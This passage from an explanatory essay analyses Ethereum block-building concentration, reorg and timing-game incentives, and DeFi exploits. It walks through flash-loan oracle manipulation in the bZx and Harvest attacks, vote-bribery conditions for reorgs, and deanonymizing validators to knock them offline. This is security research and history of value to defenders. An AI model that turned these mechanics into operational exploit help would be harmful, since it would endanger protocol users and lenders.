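If the searcher sends the trade to both builders, the trade's 0.02 ETH goes to the proposer. If the searcher sends it only to A, B can't use that value in its bid, and A has an extra 0.02 ETH to share. If the searcher sends it only to B, the trade misses the block.

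A larger exclusive trade, worth 0.05 ETH, would put B ahead by 0.15 to 0.13 and leave it 0.02 to share with the searcher. But the same trade would give A a surplus of 0.08, so A could pay more for it. *Order flow, auctions and centralisation I*, an essay on Flashbots' forum, distinguishes a lead gained through exclusive flow from one gained through better features. Rivals can copy features, but to win paid exclusive flow they must persuade its owners to break contracts and accept slower execution.

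### Why some builders start ahead

Some builders belong to trading firms, which gives them advantages beyond the trades themselves. Pai and Resnick (2023) point out in *Structural Advantages for Integrated Builders in MEV-Boost* that an independent searcher must decide how much to offer before the builders bid against each other. A firm that is both searcher and builder can wait and pay only what it takes to beat the next-best block.

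Suppose a trade is worth 0.08 ETH and the rival block is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 0.10 ETH. An independent searcher does best by offering half the trade's value, 0.04 ETH, which wins 40% of the time and earns 0.016 ETH on average. An integrated firm with the same trade wins 80% of the time, pays 0.04 ETH on average when it wins, and earns 0.032 ETH on average. In Pai and Resnick's model, with values spread evenly like this, a lone independent facing n integrated rivals earns (n/(n + 1))ⁿ of what it would earn if it were integrated too, which is 50% with one rival and 42% with three.

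Speed adds to the gap. Suppose an arbitrage is worth 0.10 ETH now and will be worth either 0.09 or 0.11 a moment later. If a slow builder bids 0.10, a faster one outbids it when the value rises and leaves it the block when the value falls, so the slow builder wins only when it has overpaid. Pai and Resnick show that the slow builder should bid nothing if the fast one can always bid last, but should bid something if the auction may end before the fast one can respond. According to *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, also on Flashbots' forum, the leading builders have moved their machines closer to the relays and subscribe to live updates of the highest bid.

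Trading firms that build blocks also gain more than neutral builders from other people's orders. Gupta, Pai and Resnick (2023) argue in *The Centralizing Effects of Private Order Flow on Proposer-Builder Separation* that private order flow complements arbitrage. A few users' transactions can decide who wins the block auction, and a winner with a trading desk also collects its own arbitrage. It will therefore outbid a neutral builder for those transactions. Gupta, Pai and Resnick also found that builders with trading desks won far more blocks after outside prices had been volatile, when there was more arbitrage to collect.

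Capponi, Jia and Olafsson (2024) studied payment for order flow, in which a builder pays a wallet or application to send it customers' transactions. According to the summary in a16z crypto's *Proposer-Builder Separation, payment for order flows, and centralization in blockchain*, Capponi argues that builders with better in-house searching have more bargaining power and pay less for order flow. Ma, Tang and Yao (2025) similarly find in *Analysis of the Order Flow Auction under Proposer-Builder Separation* that when there are two builders, the one with an advantage pays less. Both models assume that one builder starts ahead and show how the lead persists, so their agreement is not evidence of how large the lead is.

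Titan became the largest builder without being integrated with a searcher, which is hard to explain if concentration depends on ownership. In the example, A needs only exclusivity, which it can get by contract. *Boost+* describes how Banana Gun, a trading bot, bundles its customers' swaps in little-used token pools and sends the bundles only to Titan.

### What the counts show

Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, matched builders' known addresses to their payments on the ledger from 23 January 2024 to 16 April 2025. The top three builders made 85.9% of all blocks, with about 44% from Beaverbuild, 34% from Titan and 9% from rsync. Mizrach and Yoshida measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index was 3,186 for builders, about the same as for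 three equal firms. It was 1,245 for Ethereum's miners in the month before validators replaced them, equivalent to eight equal firms.

More recent counts show little improvement. The last row of the table comes from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, a live page, and covers roughly one day.

| Period | Share of blocks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | No builder above 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2023–March 2024 | Top three: 80% | *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* |
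| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild: 87.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Titan: about 50% | Sarenche and Liu |
| September 2026 | Top two: nearly 80% | Mizrach and Yoshida |
| Undated snapshot | Titan 50.6%, BuilderNet 29.9%, Quasar 15.5% | Rated |

The sources don't all count the same set of blocks, so small differences between rows mean little. Rated lists 16 active builders, which shows that open entry has done little to spread the market.

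### How much of the flow is exclusive

Measuring exclusivity is difficult because the ledger records only the winning block. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of exclusive flow covers September 2023 to August 2025, grouped transactions by the contract they called and scored each group j as

E(j) = Σ over weeks t of D(Pₜⱼ ‖ Sₜ) × √Rₜⱼ.

R is the amount the group paid builders that week, P is each builder's share of those payments, and S is each builder's share of the blocks. D measures how far P departs from S, and is zero if they match. Suppose a group pays 100 ETH in a week, all of it to a builder with half the blocks. With natural logarithms, D is ln 2, or 0.69, and the week adds 6.9 to the score. Zhang and colleagues called a flow exclusive if its score was above 108, so this one would qualify after 16 such weeks.

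The score favours large, long-lived flows. The main contract people use to trade on Uniswap barely crossed the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues removed it by hand because it serves the public. Their 75 exclusive flows are therefore better understood as large flows that go disproportionately to particular builders, and some may reach several builders.

Exclusive flow mattered most between October 2023 and October 2024, when Beaverbuild and Titan pulled ahead of other builders. After that, their daily market shares stopped tracking their payments from exclusive flows. Small builders with exclusive flow didn't grow. For example, one arbitrage contract paid builders 5,715 ETH and sent 97.4% of its volume to a builder called "I can haz block?", whose market share stayed low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exclusive flow speeds up concentration, but that the auction's design is the root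 cause because only the highest bid earns anything and winning attracts more flow.

The correlations only partly support that conclusion. A builder that already wins most blocks has little room to gain more, so its share could stop correlating with its exclusive income even if it still depended on that income. Ethereum has also used only this kind of auction since 2022, so we can't tell from the data how concentrated the market would have become under another one.

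*How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) addresses the missing data on losing blocks by using 15,097 blocks, both winning and losing, that builders submitted to one relay during eight minutes on 3 December 2024. It classifies a transaction as exclusive if it appeared only in one builder's blocks and never in the public mempool. Exclusive transactions were only 642 of the 5,576 that reached the ledger, but they paid 84% of the fees in winning blocks. Their share of fees falls to 77.2% if near-identical transactions sent to different builders count as shared.

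Yet only 7% to 8.4% of that exclusive value came from senders who dealt with a single builder. Most of the valuable transactions came from senders who used several builders and gave different transactions to each. This suggests that permanent contracts do not lock up the market and that a rival builder could still win some of these transactions.

The sample is small and underrepresents Beaverbuild. The relay received 28.3% of the blocks submitted to major relays in those auctions, and Beaverbuild sent it only 1,418 of the more than 21,000 blocks it submitted. A transaction that both Titan and Beaverbuild held could therefore look exclusive to Titan, so the 84% may be too high.

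### BNB Smart Chain's approved builders

BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance, adopted a similar separation in 2024 but admits only approved builders, who send their bids to the 40 or so validators without relays. *MEV in Binance Builder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two builders, 48Club and Blockrazor, made 46.6% and 41.3% of the blocks from April 2025 to February 2026.

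Until late May 2025, independent searchers did most of the arbitrage, and builders took a cut. Contracts linked to the two builders then began making the trades themselves, and Wang and colleagues attribute 9.63 million arbitrage trades to them. Blocks on this chain are seconds apart, so an outside searcher often has less than 200 milliseconds to deliver a bundle, while the builder, which also decides whether that bundle gets in, can add its own trade at the last moment.

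Wang and colleagues inferred which contracts the builders owned from published lists, related addresses and recurring patterns in the code, but a very active customer could leave similar traces. They also say that the two builders took about 90% of MEV profits. However, they reconstructed profits in detail only for those two, so that figure is less certain than the block shares.

### Did the auction protect validators?

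MEV-Boost was meant to prevent concentration among validators, who lock up ETH as stake and take turns as proposer in proportion to it. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2024), in *Centralization in Block Building and Proposer-Builder Separation*, modelled what would happen if some of them extracted more from each block than others. Let μ be what an operator earns per block relative to the weakest, and x its share of all stake. If every unit of stake costs the same, then in equilibrium

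μ × (1 − x)

is equal for all operators who stake. A large operator gains less from adding stake, because the extra stake partly competes with what it already has. The best operator therefore doesn't take everything. With ten rivals 90% as good, it holds about 17% of the stake. If everyone else earns only half as much per block, it holds at least half, however many rivals there are.

Reinvestment increases concentration, but slowly if the gap in earnings is small. Suppose two operators reinvest all their earnings in stake and one earns 10% more per block. By the time the ratio of its stake to the other's has doubled, the weaker operator's stake has grown about a thousandfold. With a 5% gap, it would have to grow about a millionfold. Narrowing the gap therefore helps protect small validators a great deal.

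Selling blocks narrows the gap between proposers' rewards. Bahrani and colleagues prove that when proposers can sell to k equally capable builders, any proposer's expected reward is at most 1 + O(1/log k) times any other's. The steps of their proof give a limit of about 2.1 times for five builders and 4.4 times for two. These are worst cases, in which some proposers build blocks as well as the specialists do. The theorem also requires that extremely valuable blocks are not too common, and Ethereum's payments do spike. Mizrach and Yoshida left four surges out of their revenue estimates, including one on the day ETH's price fell 27%.

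The protection appears to have worked for rewards. Proposers sell more than 90% of blocks, which suggests that few of them can do better alone. It is less certain whether the protection kept stake dispersed. The Herfindahl index for the top ten validators was 1,009 in the month after validators replaced miners, but builders were supplying only about a third of blocks one week into that month, so the auction can't have contributed much to that figure. Stake may also gather in large pools for reasons unrelated to MEV, such as convenience.

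### What concentration costs

Censorship is the best documented harm. Etherscan's *Unbundling the Current State of Proposer-Builder Separation* reported that Beaverbuild and rsync, two of the four builders then making about 90% of blocks, excluded transactions under US sanctions. Only about 40% of blocks remained open to such transactions. A sanctioned user could still get through, after an average wait of two and a half blocks, or 30 seconds. If builders of 99% of blocks had refused, the average wait would have been 20 minutes. That delay could ruin a borrower trying to add collateral before a liquidation.

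Pricing power is harder to measure. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* reports that Beaverbuild had the highest profit margin of the ten largest builders between October 2023 and March 2024, at only 5.4%, but that excludes what its own trading desk earned. Greenfield Capital, an investment firm, later estimated that Titan made about half of the blocks but took 80% to 85% of the builders' surplus. The money comes partly from proposers, who receive 0.10 ETH in the opening example for a block worth 0.13. Validators are treated equally, but all of them are paid less than they would be if builders had access to the same transactions.

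Exclusive flow also wastes opportunities. If builders A and B each hold a valuable trade that the other lacks, and the trades don't conflict, one block could contain both, but the losing builder's trade has to wait. In Pahari and Canidio's sample, 91% of the transactions that never reached a winning block were exclusive. Some belonged to ordinary users. Twelve started out exclusive to one builder, missed the block and later appeared in the public mempool, where a bot sandwiched one of them.

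Zhang and colleagues also warn of single points of failure. If Titan stopped working, other builders' bids would win and the ledger would continue, though transactions sent only to Titan would be stuck. A hacked or dishonest Titan would be more dangerous, because it sees so many private orders before they take effect.

### Remedies

BuilderNet pools order flow. Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind run it in trusted execution environments. Blockworks' *Flashbots’ BuilderNet to address Ethereum block builder centralization* (2024) presents it as a response to exclusive revenue-sharing deals between builders and applications. By January 2026, BuilderNet made 25.5% of blocks. But Zhang and colleagues found that its order flow was nearly identical to Beaverbuild's, so it mostly replaced one large builder with another. According to Greenfield Capital, several of Beaverbuild's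 suppliers, including the sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth, came to prefer Titan after the switch to BuilderNet. Pooling is voluntary, and the most valuable suppliers can leave for a builder that offers better terms.

*Boost+* would give every builder's algorithm the same transactions. It would charge nothing for trades that conflict with no others, so Banana Gun would pay nothing for most of its bundles and would save nothing on them through an exclusive deal with Titan. For bundles that do conflict, honest bidding is guaranteed to be the best strategy only when the system's own algorithm builds a more valuable block than every algorithm that builders submit. In tests on past data, it did so in 53.2% of cases.

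*Inclusion lists* limit what a dominant builder can do but don't reduce its market share. Under FOCIL, a disputed proposal for Ethereum's Hegotá upgrade, a sanctioned user who sent a transaction to the public mempool would no longer have to wait for a willing builder. The Block reports that the most explicit call to drop FOCIL came in late November 2026 from Caspar Schwarz-Schilling of the research group Ethlabs, which wants Ethereum ready for quantum computers by 2027 instead of 2029.

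*Spreading rewards among searchers* would address the problem one step earlier, because exclusive deals are worth having when a few searchers dominate. Sarenche and Liu propose an auction that runs the best submission but divides the reward by Shapley value, which is the average amount each participant adds across every order in which the participants could join. Suppose one searcher can make $1,000 from a trade and another can make $900. An ordinary auction gives the proposer about $900, the better searcher $100 and the other nothing. Dividing the reward by Shapley value would give them $650, $200 and $150.

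A searcher could claim extra shares by submitting copies of its own code, so the mechanism limits how many submissions may share and destroys part of the money. Sarenche and Liu tested it with theory and figures calibrated to Ethereum data, but nobody has deployed it. Their model leaves out arbitrage with centralized exchanges, where a finding they cite attributes 49.2% of the identified volume to two searchers. In the $1,000 example, the proposer would earn $250 less, so it would have a reason to prefer the ordinary auction.

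Some researchers want Ethereum to sell in advance the right to propose blocks, so that the protocol collects the proceeds. This reform could concentrate power further. Pai and Resnick (2024), in *Centralization in Attester-Proposer Separation*, argue that the best builder would value every future slot more than anyone else and would buy them all. In today's auction, a weaker builder can still win a block when it happens to hold the better trades. An advance sale would remove that chance, because buyers would commit before anyone knew which trades the block would contain.

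## Can extraction give someone a reason to rewrite the ledger?

Searchers, builders and proposers divide the profit from a block before the block is permanent. For a short time, a reorganization (reorg) can replace the newest blocks with an alternative version of the ledger, and whoever makes the new version can take profits that others collected in the old one. The incentive to do this depends on how much value the recent blocks contain and how much it costs to replace them.

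### Choosing between rival blocks

Under proof of work, which Ethereum used until September 2022, miners race to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block. On Ethereum this happened about every 13 seconds. Each block contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so the blocks form a chain. Sometimes two miners finish almost together and the chain splits. Miners then follow whichever branch becomes longer, and the block on the other branch goes stale, so its miner loses the reward.

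An attacker can split the chain on purpose by mining a private branch from an older block and publishing it once it is longer than the public one. An attacker with more than half of the network's computing power will eventually succeed, while one with less needs luck. Either way, the attacker gives up the rewards that the same machines would have earned by extending the public chain.

### Undercutting and the time bandit

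A fixed reward for each block makes honest mining attractive. *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* (Carlsten et al., 2016) examines what happens once that reward has shrunk and miners depend on transaction fees, which vary greatly between blocks. It describes what is now called the undercutting attack. Suppose the fixed reward is 2 ETH, and Alice mines a block that also earns her 10 ETH in fees. Few other transactions are waiting, so Bob would earn about 2 ETH by extending her block. He can instead mine a rival block that takes 6 ETH of the fees and leaves transactions worth 4 ETH for the next miner. Carol, who mines next, would earn 2 ETH on Alice's branch and 6 ETH on Bob's. If she chooses Bob's, he keeps 8 ETH and Alice gets nothing. Bob's expected earnings are higher with the rival block if he thinks the chance of others following him is above 2/8, or one in four.

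Daian and colleagues argued that MEV had already brought the danger to Ethereum, though it had seemed remote because Bitcoin's reward won't reach zero until about 2140. In about one in 300 of the blocks they studied, simple arbitrage was worth more than all the transaction fees. In January 2019 a bot made 101.6 ETH in one block by exploiting an error in the pricing formula of Bancor, an AMM exchange. The fixed reward for that block was 3 ETH, and its fees came to 0.022 ETH.

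"Flash Boys 2.0" also describes the time-bandit attack, in which an attacker rents enough computing power to produce blocks faster than the rest of the network, returns to an earlier block and rebuilds the chain from there with its own trades inserted. In the paper's example, a token on an AMM jumps from $1 to $3. The attacker rewrites the past 24 hours to make itself the buyer in every trade, so it gets the tokens cheaply and can sell them at $3. The paper multiplies 1 million by the $2 difference to get a gross profit of $2 million. Renting the computing power for a day would have cost about $1.78 million in March 2019, leaving about $220,000.

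The example mistakenly assumes "1M USD of volume" when its multiplication requires 1 million tokens. The two are the same only if every trade took place at $1, before the price jumped. If the price had climbed steadily while 1 million tokens changed hands at an even pace, the attacker would have gained an average of $1 per token, or $1 million, leaving a net loss of about $780,000 after paying the rent.

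The calculation also leaves out the block rewards on the new branch and any cleverer reordering of the day's trades, which would raise the profit. Two other omissions would lower it, namely the fall in price as the attacker sold a million tokens and the loss of confidence in Ethereum after a day of its history was rewritten. The example shows that such an attack could be profitable, but not that there were many days when it would have been.

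### The price at which a miner forks

A time bandit needs a majority of the computing power, but an ordinary miner might try to replace a single block. In *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2021) calculated when this is worthwhile, using a Markov decision process, a method for finding the best sequence of choices when chance affects the result of each one. In their model, an honest miner has taken an MEV opportunity, and a second miner decides whether to work on a private branch in which it takes the opportunity itself. If the second miner has 10% of Ethereum's computing power, it does better by forking when the opportunity is worth more than four block rewards.

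The model makes these assumptions:

- One miner is willing to fork, cares only about money and can't cut others off from the network.
- Everyone else mines honestly, and nobody joins the attacker's branch while the two are the same length.
- Accidental splits make 5.72% of blocks stale, the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured.
- Stale blocks earn nothing, although Ethereum at that time paid a partial reward for some of them.
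- The attack succeeds when the private branch has at least two blocks and is longer than the public one.

A rough calculation shows what the miner has to weigh. If the honest block is already out, a miner with 10% of the power must find the next two blocks itself to overtake it. The chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and success brings the prize V and two block rewards. Honest mining over the same stretch would earn 0.11 rewards on average: 0.1 for the first block, and 0.01 for the second, which the attempt reaches only one time in ten. Forking is therefore better if

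0.01 × (V + 2) > 0.11,

so V must exceed nine block rewards.

That is more than twice the published threshold, probably because Zhou and colleagues borrowed their model from research on double-spending, which means taking back a payment after receiving the goods. A double-spender can start the private branch level with the public one, while a miner who reacts to a published block starts one behind. Four block rewards is therefore probably too low a threshold for a lone miner with 10% of the mining power. Undercutting could lower the threshold again, because a miner who shares the prize may persuade others to join.

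The threshold also falls steeply with size. For a pool with 35% of the power, the same calculation gives 1.9 block rewards.

### Twelve days in February 2022

Qin and colleagues found at least 2,407 blocks between December 2018 and August 2021 in which the extracted value exceeded the published threshold of four times the block reward and fees. In the largest case, the extracted value was 8,453.9 ETH, or 616.6 times the reward and fees.

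Piet, Fairoze and Weaver (2022), in *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines*, looked for actual attacks. They searched for MEV in 74,528 blocks that their own Ethereum node collected from 12 to 24 February 2022. Two pools were above the 10% mark, Ethermine with 35% of the computing power and F2Pool with 14%. In four blocks, the total MEV exceeded four block rewards, and in two of those the miner's share alone exceeded four block rewards. Another miner could have replaced those two blocks without changing their contents, because the searchers' payments would have gone to the new block's miner.

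Licensing extraction can have the side effect of giving miners a reason to rewrite the ledger. Qin and colleagues warned that the more of their profit bots bid in sealed auctions, the more a rival miner can win by forking the chain. The auctions also turn that profit into a direct payment, so the rival needs no trading skill to take it.

Piet and colleagues found no traces of an attack and didn't test why, though they expected attacks to start soon. One possible explanation is that the gain was too small. For a prize of five block rewards, the rough calculation gives Ethermine an average gain of 0.385 rewards per attempt, or about $2,300 at the time. Ethermine's share of the fixed block rewards over the same 12 days was worth about $156 million, although a pool passes most of that on to its members. A few thousand dollars would have been a poor return for the risk that members would leave,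 searchers would stop sending bundles or the price of ETH would fall. The model doesn't include these risks.

Small attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Since about one block in 17 went stale by accident, a single replaced block would not have stood out. Piet and colleagues' program waited until 30 further blocks had confirmed a block before analyzing it, so its main data would have missed any block that had been replaced. Their result is good evidence that nobody rewrote long stretches of history, but weaker evidence that nobody tried to steal a single block.

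### Votes instead of computing power

Under proof of stake, validators follow the branch with more votes when the chain splits, so an attacker can't rent machines to outrun the network. In each 12-second slot, a committee of validators votes on the proposer's block. Each validator votes once per epoch of 32 slots, and there were more than a million validators in 2024, so roughly 31,000 voted in each slot.

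A block becomes final after about two epochs, or 13 minutes, when validators holding two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if at least a third of the stake votes for both, and Ethereum destroys the deposits of validators who do that. With a million validators at 32 ETH each, a third of the stake is about 10.7 million ETH, over 1,200 times the largest MEV opportunity that Qin and colleagues found in one block. Someone who only wants the MEV therefore has no reason to rewrite a whole day, as in the time-bandit example.

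Blocks from the last few minutes are less secure. Ethereum's rules give a new block that arrives on time a temporary bonus worth 40% of one slot's votes. The next proposer can't normally use this bonus to discard a block that nearly the whole committee has supported. But if the earlier block arrived late and drew few votes, the bonus can outweigh them. Some Ethereum software deliberately replaces such blocks to discourage lateness.

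Proof of stake also lets validators plan, because they learn at least an epoch ahead who will propose in which slot. Miners never knew who would find the next block. *SoK: Speedy Secure Finality* (2025), a survey of Ethereum's voting rules, distinguishes attacks on a block the attacker has already seen from attacks on a block that doesn't exist yet. In the simplest case of the second kind, an attacker proposes in slots 1 and 3, and an honest validator proposes in slot 2.

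1. The attacker makes block 1 but keeps it secret, and its own validators vote for it secretly.
2. The honest proposer thinks that slot 1 was missed, and attaches block 2 to the block before it.
3. The attacker publishes block 1 with its votes, and attaches block 3 to it. If this branch has more votes, block 2 drops out, and the attacker can use its transactions.

Replacing k blocks gives the attacker 12k more seconds in which to collect MEV. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) works out when the attack succeeds if the attacker also pays other validators for their votes through a smart contract. Let x be the share of votes that the attacker owns or buys, a the number of secret blocks at the start, h the number of honest blocks to remove, and p the bonus. The condition is

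(a + h) × x + p > h × (1 − x).

With a = h = 1 and p = 0.4, this gives x > 20%. To remove two honest blocks, the attacker needs 32%. An attacker with 10% of the stake who wants to remove one block would have to bribe about 11% of the other validators, or roughly 6,250 voters over the two slots. This theoretical result doesn't show that thousands of validators would change their software to sell a vote, but automatic payment by a contract removes one obstacle, since neither side has to trust the other.

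### Waiting for a better block

A proposer can profit from its control of the slot without replacing any existing blocks. *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* (2023) describes the proposer as having a total monopoly on the block's release during its 12-second slot. The proposer is supposed to publish at the start of the slot, but the committee doesn't vote until four seconds in. Builders raise their bids as new transactions and prices arrive, so a proposer can sell the block for more by waiting, a practice researchers call a timing game.

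*Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) models the choice. A block needs at least K votes to count. Let U be the fees and MEV available at the start of the slot, v(δ) the extra value from a delay of δ, and M(δ) the probability of still getting K votes. The proposer chooses the delay that makes

M(δ) × (U + v(δ))

as large as possible. The model leaves out the fixed reward because it doesn't grow with time, but a proposer whose block fails loses that too, so the invented figures below include it.

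| Delay (seconds) | Fees and MEV (ETH) | Fixed reward (ETH) | Chance of enough votes | Expected income (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 99% | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 85% | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 30% | 0.048 |

The most profitable delay here is two seconds, which earns the proposer about 15% more than following the rules. Most of the extra money comes from the next proposer, who would otherwise have collected the transactions that arrived in those two seconds. If every proposer waits two seconds, blocks are still 12 seconds apart and nobody earns more. But each block now has two seconds to reach the committee instead of four. Validators with slow connections will miss the deadline more often, and the next proposer can replace a block that has too few votes.

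*Time is Money: Strategic Timing Games in Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (2023) found that proposers on Ethereum could profit by publishing blocks late but were not yet doing so to capture more MEV. Those who published late evidently had other reasons. The finding dates from Ethereum's first year of proof of stake, and operators have had time to learn since. *Let Leaders Play Games* assumes that rational proposers will delay, and looks for a rule change that brings the delay close to zero.

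### Knocking the previous proposer offline

If a proposer misses its slot, its transactions wait for the next one. The next proposer then has two slots' worth of fees and MEV to sell, and no rival block to outvote. Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues showed in *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) that the next proposer could try to cause the miss. The schedule shows which validator comes before it but not that validator's IP address, which they found a way to work out.

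Ethereum divides the committees' votes among 64 channels, and by default a computer relays votes from only two of them. If a computer repeatedly passes on one validator's votes from many other channels, that validator probably runs on it. Heimbach and colleagues listened for three days with four computers and located more than 15% of all validators. The Ethereum Foundation paid them a reward for reporting the flaw.

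An attacker who has found the address could flood the computer with traffic or divert its connection. The disruption needs to last only four seconds, until the committee votes. Heimbach and colleagues describe this attack as possible but report no case of it. Someone with one validator among a million gets a turn only about every 139 days, so the attack suits large operators better, though they have more to lose if somebody traces it to them. Small validators are easier targets, since many large operators probably protect their machines.

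Heimbach and colleagues also located over 19,000 validators on one computer. If it had no backup, an attacker who disconnected it could suppress nearly 140 blocks a day. Cutting off more than a third of all validators would stop blocks from becoming final and leave a growing stretch of the ledger open to reorgs.

(In 2023 a validator did replace a block, but one that a relay had shown it before the block entered the ledger.)

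### The record and the money that depends on it

A rational attacker leaves the record alone as long as

q × V < C,

where q is the chance that the altered version prevails, V is the profit from altering it, and C is the cost: lost rewards, forfeited deposits, rented machines and bribes. The protocol largely sets C. V depends on what people do with the ledger, and it can rise without any change in the protocol's rules. Bancor's pricing error raised the value of one block to over 30 times its fixed reward, and the miners who were supposed to protect that block had no say in it.

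V can also come from outside the ledger. Daian and colleagues point out that a time bandit could sell its cheap tokens on a centralized exchange. A designer who compares the cost of an attack only with the value of assets on the ledger may therefore underestimate the danger.

Proof of stake made C enormous for blocks older than about 13 minutes, but much lower for newer ones. Someone who sells a car for ETH can wait for the payment to become final before handing over the keys. Arbitrage bots, lending contracts and AMMs can't wait, because they act on the latest prices. Trading therefore adds most of its extractable value to the newest blocks, which cost the least to rewrite.

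## What happens when an attacker needs no capital and little skill?

Attackers used to need a lot of money to exploit a smart contract by moving a market or winning a vote, and finding a flaw took an expert. In 2020, flash loans removed most of the need for attackers to use their own money, and AI agents are now reducing the need for expertise.

### A loan that cannot default

A flash loan is an uncollateralized loan that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Most lending contracts demand collateral because they can't pursue an anonymous borrower. A flash lender doesn't need it because Ethereum transactions are all-or-nothing. The lending contract pays out the money, lets the borrower's code run and then checks that the money has come back with the fee. If it hasn't, the contract raises an error, which undoes the whole transaction, including the loan. The borrower's identity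 and wealth therefore don't matter, and the contract can lend its entire pool to anyone. The lender still bears the risk of a bug in its own code.

*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an arbitrage from 31 July 2020. Two pools on the exchange Curve offered slightly different rates between USDC and DAI, two tokens pegged to the dollar.

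1. The trader's contract borrowed 2,048,000 USDC.
2. It exchanged the USDC for DAI in the pool where DAI was cheaper.
3. It exchanged the DAI for USDC in the other pool.
4. It repaid the loan and the fee. At 0.09%, the rate charged by the large lender Aave, the fee would be 1,843 USDC and the repayment 2,049,843.

The trader made 16,182 USDC. If that figure is net of the fee, the two exchanges returned 0.88% more than they received. If they had returned less than 2,049,843 USDC, the transaction would have reversed and cost the trader only the network's fee. Someone with $20,000 of their own could have made a few hundred dollars at most from the same price gap.

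By September 2020, Aave's pool held more than $1 billion. Other lenders competed on price. *Flashot* (2021) lists a fee of 0.3% on Uniswap, almost none on dYdX and none on bZx.

Most borrowers used flash loans for routine work. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September 2020 and found that they were used mainly for arbitrage and liquidation. If collateral sells at a 5% discount, a bot that repays a $1 million debt gains about $52,600, before a $900 fee for borrowing the $1 million. Lenders therefore don't have to rely on a few rich liquidators. More bots can compete for each liquidation or arbitrage, which reduces what the winner keeps.

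### Prices that one trade can move

Some contracts need an asset's price, and many early ones read it from a single AMM pool. In the pool with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a trader who wants to double the price of ETH has to spend about $828,000. If the trader stops there, arbitrageurs will correct the price and the trader will lose about $243,000. But a trader who sells the ETH back within the same transaction gets everything back except the fees, because nobody else can act in between. With a pool fee of 0.3%, the round trip costs about $5,000. A flash loan from Aave supplies the $828,000 for roughly $750 more, so the attacker doesn't need the capital that the contract's designer was relying on being hard to find. A contract that relies on this price is therefore worth attacking if a false reading would cost it more than about $6,000.

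In February 2020, attackers exploited bZx twice in four days. bZx lent money to traders for leveraged bets. On 15 February, someone took a flash loan of 10,000 ETH and used 1,300 of it as the deposit on a leveraged trade. bZx added 4,338 ETH of its lenders' money and bought WBTC, a token that tracks Bitcoin, from a Uniswap pool. The pool held only 2,818 ETH, so bZx paid 109.79 ETH per WBTC, three times the earlier price of 36.55. The attacker sold WBTC borrowed elsewhere into the same pool at the inflated price, then bought WBTC back more cheaply over the next two days.

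Qin and colleagues calculate that bZx's lenders lost 2,331 ETH and that the attacker gained 1,194 ETH (about $350,000). Arbitrageurs could capture much of the difference, since correcting the pool's price was worth about $286,000. bZx had assumed that a trader's deposit would cover the loss on a trade, which is reasonable only if the trade is small compared with the market. Its code included a check for positions worth less than their debts, but the contract didn't call it properly.

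The attack on 18 February exploited bZx's reliance on prices from two small markets to value collateral. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH and spent 900 of it in those markets on sUSD, another dollar token, which pushed its price to about two and a half times the normal level. The attacker then bought more sUSD elsewhere at the normal price and used all of it as collateral. bZx valued the collateral at about 10,140 ETH, enough to borrow 6,799. Its true value was 4,099 ETH, so the attacker had no reason to repay the loan. The lenders lost 2,700 ETH and the attacker gained 2,381, or about $635,000. The attacker had overpaid for sUSD in the two small markets by the remaining 319 ETH. bZx had in effect assumed that nobody would spend 319 ETH to distort a price, even if doing so made it possible to take 2,700 ETH from its lenders.

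In October 2020 an attacker took $33.8 million from Harvest, an investment protocol, by manipulating the price in a Curve pool that it relied on. Werner, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi)*, stress that wealthy traders could carry out such attacks with their own money. Flash loans let far more people do so. The second attacker of bZx used a flash loan of ETH worth about $2.1 million and paid $119 in transaction fees.

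### Slower prices

A contract can use an average price over time, which a flash loan can barely move. If it averages the pool's price over 30 minutes, or 150 blocks, doubling the price for one block raises the average by less than 1%. The attacker must also leave the false price in place until the next block, where arbitrageurs can collect the $243,000. Somebody who proposes several blocks in a row could keep the arbitrageurs out, but would still have to hold the false price for many blocks to move the average much.

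The drawback is delay. If ETH suddenly falls by 20%, the average will have fallen by only 10% after 15 minutes. A lender that uses it will liquidate loans late, and meanwhile people can borrow too much against ETH. A shorter window reduces the delay but makes the average cheaper to manipulate.

Alternatively, a contract can take its price from publishers who report an asset's price on outside exchanges. A trade in one pool then has little effect, but the contract depends on the publishers, and its price goes out of date between their reports. The outside price can also be wrong. According to Werner and colleagues, an unusual price for DAI on the exchange Coinbase triggered liquidations on Compound, a large lending protocol, in November 2020.

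### Votes that an attacker can borrow

Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a dollar-pegged token, let its users vote on changes to its code. Users who deposited assets received a token called Stalk, and their voting power depended on how much of it they held. According to Halborn, a security firm, a two-thirds majority could enact a proposal after 24 hours instead of waiting for the standard process. The 24 hours began when the proposal was made, so an attacker could wait until that period was over to acquire the votes.

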